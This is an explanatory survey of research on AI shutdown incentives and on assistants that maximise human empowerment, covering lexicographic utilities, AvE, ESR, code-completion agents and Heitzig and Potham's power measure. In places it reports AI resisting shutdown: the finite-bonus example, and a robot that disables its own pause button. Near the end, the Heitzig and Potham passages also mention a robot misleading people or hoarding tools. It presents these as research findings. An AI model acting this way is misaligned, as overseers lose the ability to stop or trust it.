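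Suppose each task is worth at most 10 points and the bonus for obeying a shutdown order is 100. The assistant won't ignore the order for the sake of one task. But if ignoring it would let the assistant finish 11 tasks worth 10 points each, it gains 110 and loses 100, so it stays on. Any larger finite bonus also fails if there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work because every obedient plan would then score infinity, and the assistant couldn't tell good work from bad.

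The paper's solution is a lexicographic utility, which ranks plans by obedience first and uses the tasks only to break ties. These preferences are non-Archimedean, because no number of finished tasks can make up for one act of disobedience. The paper suggests building the bonus or ranking into the assistant, because either would be hard to learn from examples. For instance, if most of the examples showed people wanting a shutdown but left out the instruction, the assistant would learn to prefer shutting down.

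Defenders of expected utility can reply that a finite bonus is enough if the total value of all tasks has a limit. If each round brings at most 10 points and the assistant discounts the future by 1% per round, the total can't exceed 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000 points, so a bonus of 1,001 always outweighs the tasks. The argument for a lexicographic utility therefore requires that the total value of the tasks can grow without limit.

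Strict priority also handles small risks badly. The paper gives the example of a robot for which "do not kill" comes before everything else. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to drive to get coffee. Similarly, if going out for coffee raised the chance of missing a shutdown order by one in a trillion, an assistant with a lexicographic utility would stay put, while one with a bonus of 1,001 would go, because the risk would lower its expected utility by only about a billionth of a point.

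The paper answers that a shutdown order is much clearer than "do not kill", and that designers can arrange for people or equipment to take over safely, as a pilot does when the autopilot switches off. That makes strict priority more workable for shutdown than for most moral rules, but some small risk of missing the order remains. A finite bonus handles such risks sensibly, but designers must know in advance the most the assistant could gain from its tasks. If they guess too low, the assistant again has a reason to resist being switched off.

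## Helping by widening the human's options

An assistant can give a person more options without knowing what they want now or will want next year. Some researchers make this the assistant's whole aim. As in the earlier models, the assistant changes what the human can achieve, but it doesn't try to work out what the human prefers. It tries to increase the human's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next.

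### Counting doors in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 by treating the world as a communication channel, with the person's action as the input and a later state as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the later state could carry about the action:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)].

Here s is the present state, A is an action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state some fixed number of steps later, I is mutual information and H is entropy. The first entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the action is known. The maximum is over every way the person could choose among their actions, including ways they would never use.

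Suppose a person has to leave a room, and each open door leads somewhere different. With one open door they end up in the same place whatever they do, so their empowerment is log₂1, or zero bits. With four open doors it is log₂4, or 2 bits. If they could also stay in the room, their empowerment would be 1 bit with one open door and about 2.3 bits with four.

Unreliable doors add much less. If each of the four doors leads to the intended place half the time and to each of the other three places one time in six, empowerment is only about 0.2 bits. Some doors add nothing. In an example from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), one of four doors is too small for the person and two lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the person two destinations, or 1 bit, and so does opening just two well-chosen doors.

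### Assistance via Empowerment

In AvE ("Assistance via Empowerment"), the assistant receives an ordinary reward, such as a penalty for collisions, plus a constant times the human's empowerment.

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and the assistant could move the blocks. They compared the empowerment assistant with one that inferred the person's goal. With the person trapped in the centre, the goal-inferring assistant always succeeded when given a short list of candidate goals that included the true one, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when the list omitted the true goal and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

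The assistant that tried to infer the person's goal failed by moving a block onto it. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would have moved the block away.

Computing empowerment exactly was too slow for real-time use, so the researchers used a rough proxy in a study with people. The assistant simulated ten random futures from each state and measured how widely their end points varied. Twenty people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags, with a copilot that could override their controls. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot was trained with the empowerment bonus and 17% of the time when it was trained without it. With the bonus, the copilot learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer.

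This was an early success with real users, but the copilot's reward in both conditions still depended on landing in the right place, which the copilot couldn't see. The study therefore measures the benefit of adding empowerment to a goal-based reward, not of using empowerment alone. When the researchers gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

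### Learning which actions make a difference

Random simulations become less useful as the world grows more complicated. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, introduced a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), which learns from what the human actually does. Its objective is effective empowerment:

E(πH, πR) = the expected sum over t of γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ).

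Here aₜ is the human's action at time t, and s⁺ is a state a random number of steps later, usually further ahead when the discount factor γ is closer to 1. The formula uses the human's actual policy πH and the assistant's policy πR, so it doesn't take a maximum. Someone who uses four reliable doors equally often has 2 bits of effective empowerment in that room. Someone who uses one door 70% of the time and each of the others 10% has about 1.4 bits, and someone who always uses the same door has none.

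To estimate this, the assistant trains neural networks that turn situations into lists of numbers, or vectors. One vector, φ, describes the present state together with both players' actions. A second, φ′, leaves out the human's action, and a third, ψ, describes a future state. Training makes φ and φ′ match the ψ of a state that really followed, and not those of states drawn from other moments. The assistant's reward is then

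(φ − φ′) · ψ ≈ log [P(future state | human's action) / P(future state)],

with both probabilities also conditional on the present state. If someone who uses four doors equally often picks the garden door and reaches the garden, their choice raised the probability of being there from 1/4 to 1. The reward is log₂4, or 2 bits. If only the garden door had been open, they would have ended up there anyway, and the reward would have been zero. Standard reinforcement learning then finds a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible over time. The assistant needs to see the human's actions, but it needs no list of goals and no theory of how the human chooses.

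Myers and colleagues tested ESR on the grid of blocks. With two blocks, it learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did as well. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They also tested ESR in the cooking game *Overcooked*, with a simulated cook trained to imitate people.

| Kitchen | ESR | Assistant that infers the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
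|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a second pot was nearly full. ESR scored highest in all three kitchens. But the reward-inferring assistant barely matched random play in two of them and scored far below random play in the third, so ESR's win over it is little evidence of how ESR compares with a good goal-inferring assistant. None of these tests involved real people.

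### When empowerment leads to reward

A person with more influence over the future isn't necessarily better off. Myers and colleagues prove a link between the two under four assumptions:

- The human's possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states, so that no state is more likely to be desirable than another.
- Every state can be reached eventually.
- The human is Boltzmann-rational with reliability β, given how the assistant behaves.
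- The discount factor is close enough to 1, so that the distant future matters.

Effective empowerment E then satisfies

√E ≤ (β/e) × J,

where e is about 2.718 and J, which lies between 0 and 1, is the human's expected reward averaged over all the possible reward functions.

The proof has two main steps. The first is that, in the long run, where the human ends up depends on their reward function and no longer on any single early action. An early action can therefore carry information about the distant future only through what it reveals about the reward function. The second step limits how much it can reveal. A Boltzmann-rational human's actions depend strongly on their reward function only if some actions are worth much more to them than others, which requires that they have substantial reward to gain.

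Rearranging the theorem gives a guaranteed minimum average reward of (e/β) × √E. If E is 0.5 (in natural-logarithm units), this minimum is about 0.38 when β is 5 and about 0.04 when β is 50, so the guarantee is weakest for the most reliable people. Raising E raises the minimum but does not necessarily raise the reward itself.

The assumptions are also restrictive. People want some states more often than others, and helping on average across all possible goals doesn't guarantee helping a person with a particular one. The long-run step of the argument fails if an early action has permanent effects, as when opening one gate locks the other for good.

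### Code completion that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. Such assistants often begin well but then write a function the programmer didn't want. The researchers trained theirs to finish the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

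The method cuts each finished program in the training data at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each word that follows. It keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold the designer sets, and trains the assistant to suggest that continuation. With η at 0.32, the limit is about 0.8. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.6, the first three together have a probability of 0.94, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.56, so the assistant learns to suggest only the first three.

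A person's empowerment, measured as the information their next word carries about the rest of the program, can't exceed the entropy of that word. If the word is predictable, writing it gives the person little influence, so the assistant may as well write it. But a word that is hard to predict may also give the person little influence. For example, the assistant leaves the name of a variable to the programmer because it is hard to predict, although the name makes no difference to what the program does.

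In simulations with a language model as the programmer, a small assistant trained this way helped solve 17.6% of 554 competition problems. The best alternative version of the assistant helped solve 7.0%. Eighteen people then tested the trained assistant against the untrained model, whose suggestions the researchers limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Neither the participants nor the researchers running the sessions knew which assistant was which.

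| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

On these averages, people accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and about 21 from the other, so the gain came from fewer interruptions and less clearing up. For this study the researchers set η to 4, which lets a suggestion continue until its probability falls to one in 16. That is a loose threshold for "obvious", and people still rejected more than nine suggestions in ten. The researchers didn't report whether participants solved more problems with the trained assistant.

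### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Channel capacity has no place for human error. It credits a person with every outcome they could bring about in principle, even if the right button is one of thousands. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham propose a measure that counts the goals a person could actually attain:

W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V(g)².

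The sum runs over all the goals g the person might have, and V(g) is the probability that they would attain g if they wanted it. The robot needs only a model of what the person would do for each goal, and never estimates which goal they have.

Four doors that always lead to the intended place still give 2 bits. If the person picks the wrong door one time in ten, X is 4 × 0.9², or 3.24, and W is 1.7 bits. Because the probabilities are squared, two certain outcomes give more bits than four outcomes that the person can attain only half the time each (1 bit compared with zero).

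In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, published in August 2026, the same researchers prove that much of the measure's form follows from simple requirements, though the square is a choice. For instance, adding an unattainable goal must not change the result, and power in two unrelated parts of life must add up. Only the logarithm of a sum of powers of V(g), with an exponent greater than 1, meets these and five other requirements. The researchers also show that with an exponent of 1, the measure is never lower than channel capacity for a perfectly rational person facing a single choice, but can be lower for a person who makes mistakes.

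When there are several people, the robot in the 2025 proposal adds up 1/X over everyone at each time step and raises the sum to a power slightly above 1. It acts to minimise the discounted total of these values over time. Suppose two people have four attainable goals each, so the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If one of them loses a goal, the other needs two more to bring the sum back to 0.5, because 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. If one of them loses two goals, that person's term alone is 0.5, so no number of extra goals for the other can make up for the loss. Because of the exponent, plenty later also doesn't fully compensate for a shortage now.

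The maximisation is "soft" because the robot favours better actions but does not always take the best one, in case the measure has missed something important. The drawback is that it will occasionally take a very bad action. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot controlling a switch that could destroy the world would have some chance of using it.

### What such a robot would do

In the first of several small examples, the robot can do task A or task B, and the human has two buttons. If the robot simply does A, the human can attain one goal, so their power is zero bits. If the robot commits itself to doing A for one button and B for the other, and the human presses the right one 90% of the time, X is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, which gives 0.7 bits. If the robot plans to obey the buttons but doesn't say so, the human presses at random in the model, and power falls to −1 bit. The robot therefore tells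 the human what each button does, as long as the human presses the right one more than about 71% of the time.

The second example addresses the complaint that more options can be a burden. By the channel-capacity measure, an extra option never hurts, but a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when choosing from a longer list. If each option fulfils a different goal, the best number of options is about e^β − 1. For β = 2 this is six, which gives the person 1.1 bits, compared with 0.6 bits for two options and −0.2 for 50. The result depends on how accurately the robot estimates β, and the model counts only the errors that a long list causes, not the time or worry.

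The robot also asks for confirmation. With a 10% error rate and a patient human, one confirmation raises V(g) from 0.90 to 0.984 and two raise it to 0.988, but a third lowers it because of the delay. The robot therefore asks twice and then obeys.

The results on switching the robot off are less reassuring. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help, and in each round there is a 1% chance that they press any given working button. The robot usually leaves its pause button working and disables the button that would destroy it. But if the person depends on the robot so heavily that they could attain only about one goal without it, the robot disables both buttons, so the person can't stop it.

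Heitzig and Potham list other incentives that they think may be undesirable. The robot might mislead people about what others will do, if false expectations led them to cooperate. It might also keep tools that only it can use, and so gain more power than the people it is helping. The objective is intended for general-purpose systems, but they tested it in one small simulated grid world, where the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the person's way.

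### Doors nobody wants

Measures that count every option equally can favour useless ones. Suppose an assistant can open either the door to the garden or the doors to three store rooms, and the person wants to go to the garden. Such a measure assigns log₂3, or about 1.6 bits, to opening the store rooms and zero to opening the garden.

Effective empowerment partly avoids this problem, since opening a door the person would never use does not increase it. But a person who always goes to the garden is perfectly predictable, so opening the garden door does not increase their effective empowerment either. Ellis and colleagues' assistant would handle this case well, because it takes predictable steps on the person's behalf.

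Another reply, which Heitzig and Potham consider in a supplement, is to give more weight to goals the human is more likely to have. If the garden has a weight of 1 and each store room 0.1, the assistant opens the garden door. But somebody has to choose the weights, which brings back part of the problem that empowerment was meant to avoid. This may be the easier part, because Heitzig and Potham expect language models to list the goals that people generally have, without data on the individual.

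*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, defines empowerment differently, centring it on a person's own values. By this definition, an assistant that replaces the user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering them, even if it means well. Losing a skill to technology doesn't count as disempowerment in itself, whereas a measure based on attainable outcomes would record a loss if the person could then do less.

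### The person next to the user

An assistant that gives its user more options may leave other people with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study a bystander who shares the space with the user but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. They define the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total effective empowerment over time is lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

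The theorem is little more than a sum of the bystander's losses and gains. Suppose that, compared with a random assistant, the assistant takes five more actions that help the user and lower the bystander's total by at least 0.2 bits each. The bystander loses at least 1 bit from these actions and ends up worse off unless the assistant's other actions restore that much. The experiments are more informative, and compared two objectives for the assistant on 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes.

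| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered by an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment | By one that infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any fall, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could score near 50% by chance, but the 96% is much harder to explain that way. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever they moved near the user, perhaps because it treated them as interference. The empowerment assistant modelled the bystander as moving at random and planned around them. It could still do harm by neglect, for instance by leaving a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user.

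Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. A plain sum doesn't prevent unequal outcomes, because 4 bits for the user and none for the bystander add up to the same total as 2 bits each. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, where a lower sum is better, the equal split does much better, with 0.5 instead of about 1.06.

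No formula determines whose empowerment should count. Myers and colleagues warn that reversing the sign of their objective would produce an assistant that limits what a person can do, and that someone could use such an assistant against political opponents.

### Finishing the job

Achieving something often means giving up alternatives. A craft that has landed can't land anywhere else, which is why the copilot kept hovering when its bonus was too large. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer holiday options. Their objective could give an assistant a reason to obstruct that decision, although they don't want it to.

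Du and colleagues suggest that an assistant should help with a specific goal when it can infer one reliably, and widen the person's options otherwise. Heitzig and Potham instead use a measure that counts a goal only if the person could really attain it, so a robot that never let anyone land would lose credit for every landing site. For the same reason, their robot obeys after asking for confirmation.

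The reply works less well for choices that permanently rule out many other goals. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. If the person has 100 attainable goals, a robot that takes the future into account hands over the pill only if the chance of their taking it is below about one in a million per round. That seems sensible for a coma, but the same arithmetic applies to the family. Suppose they have 100 attainable goals. The option of having a child would add one more, but having the child would halve the number of other goals they could attain. Having the option lowers 1/X by about 0.0001 per round, while having had the child raises it by 0.01, so one round after the child arrives outweighs about 100 rounds of having the option. The robot would readily offer the choice only to families who were very unlikely to take it.
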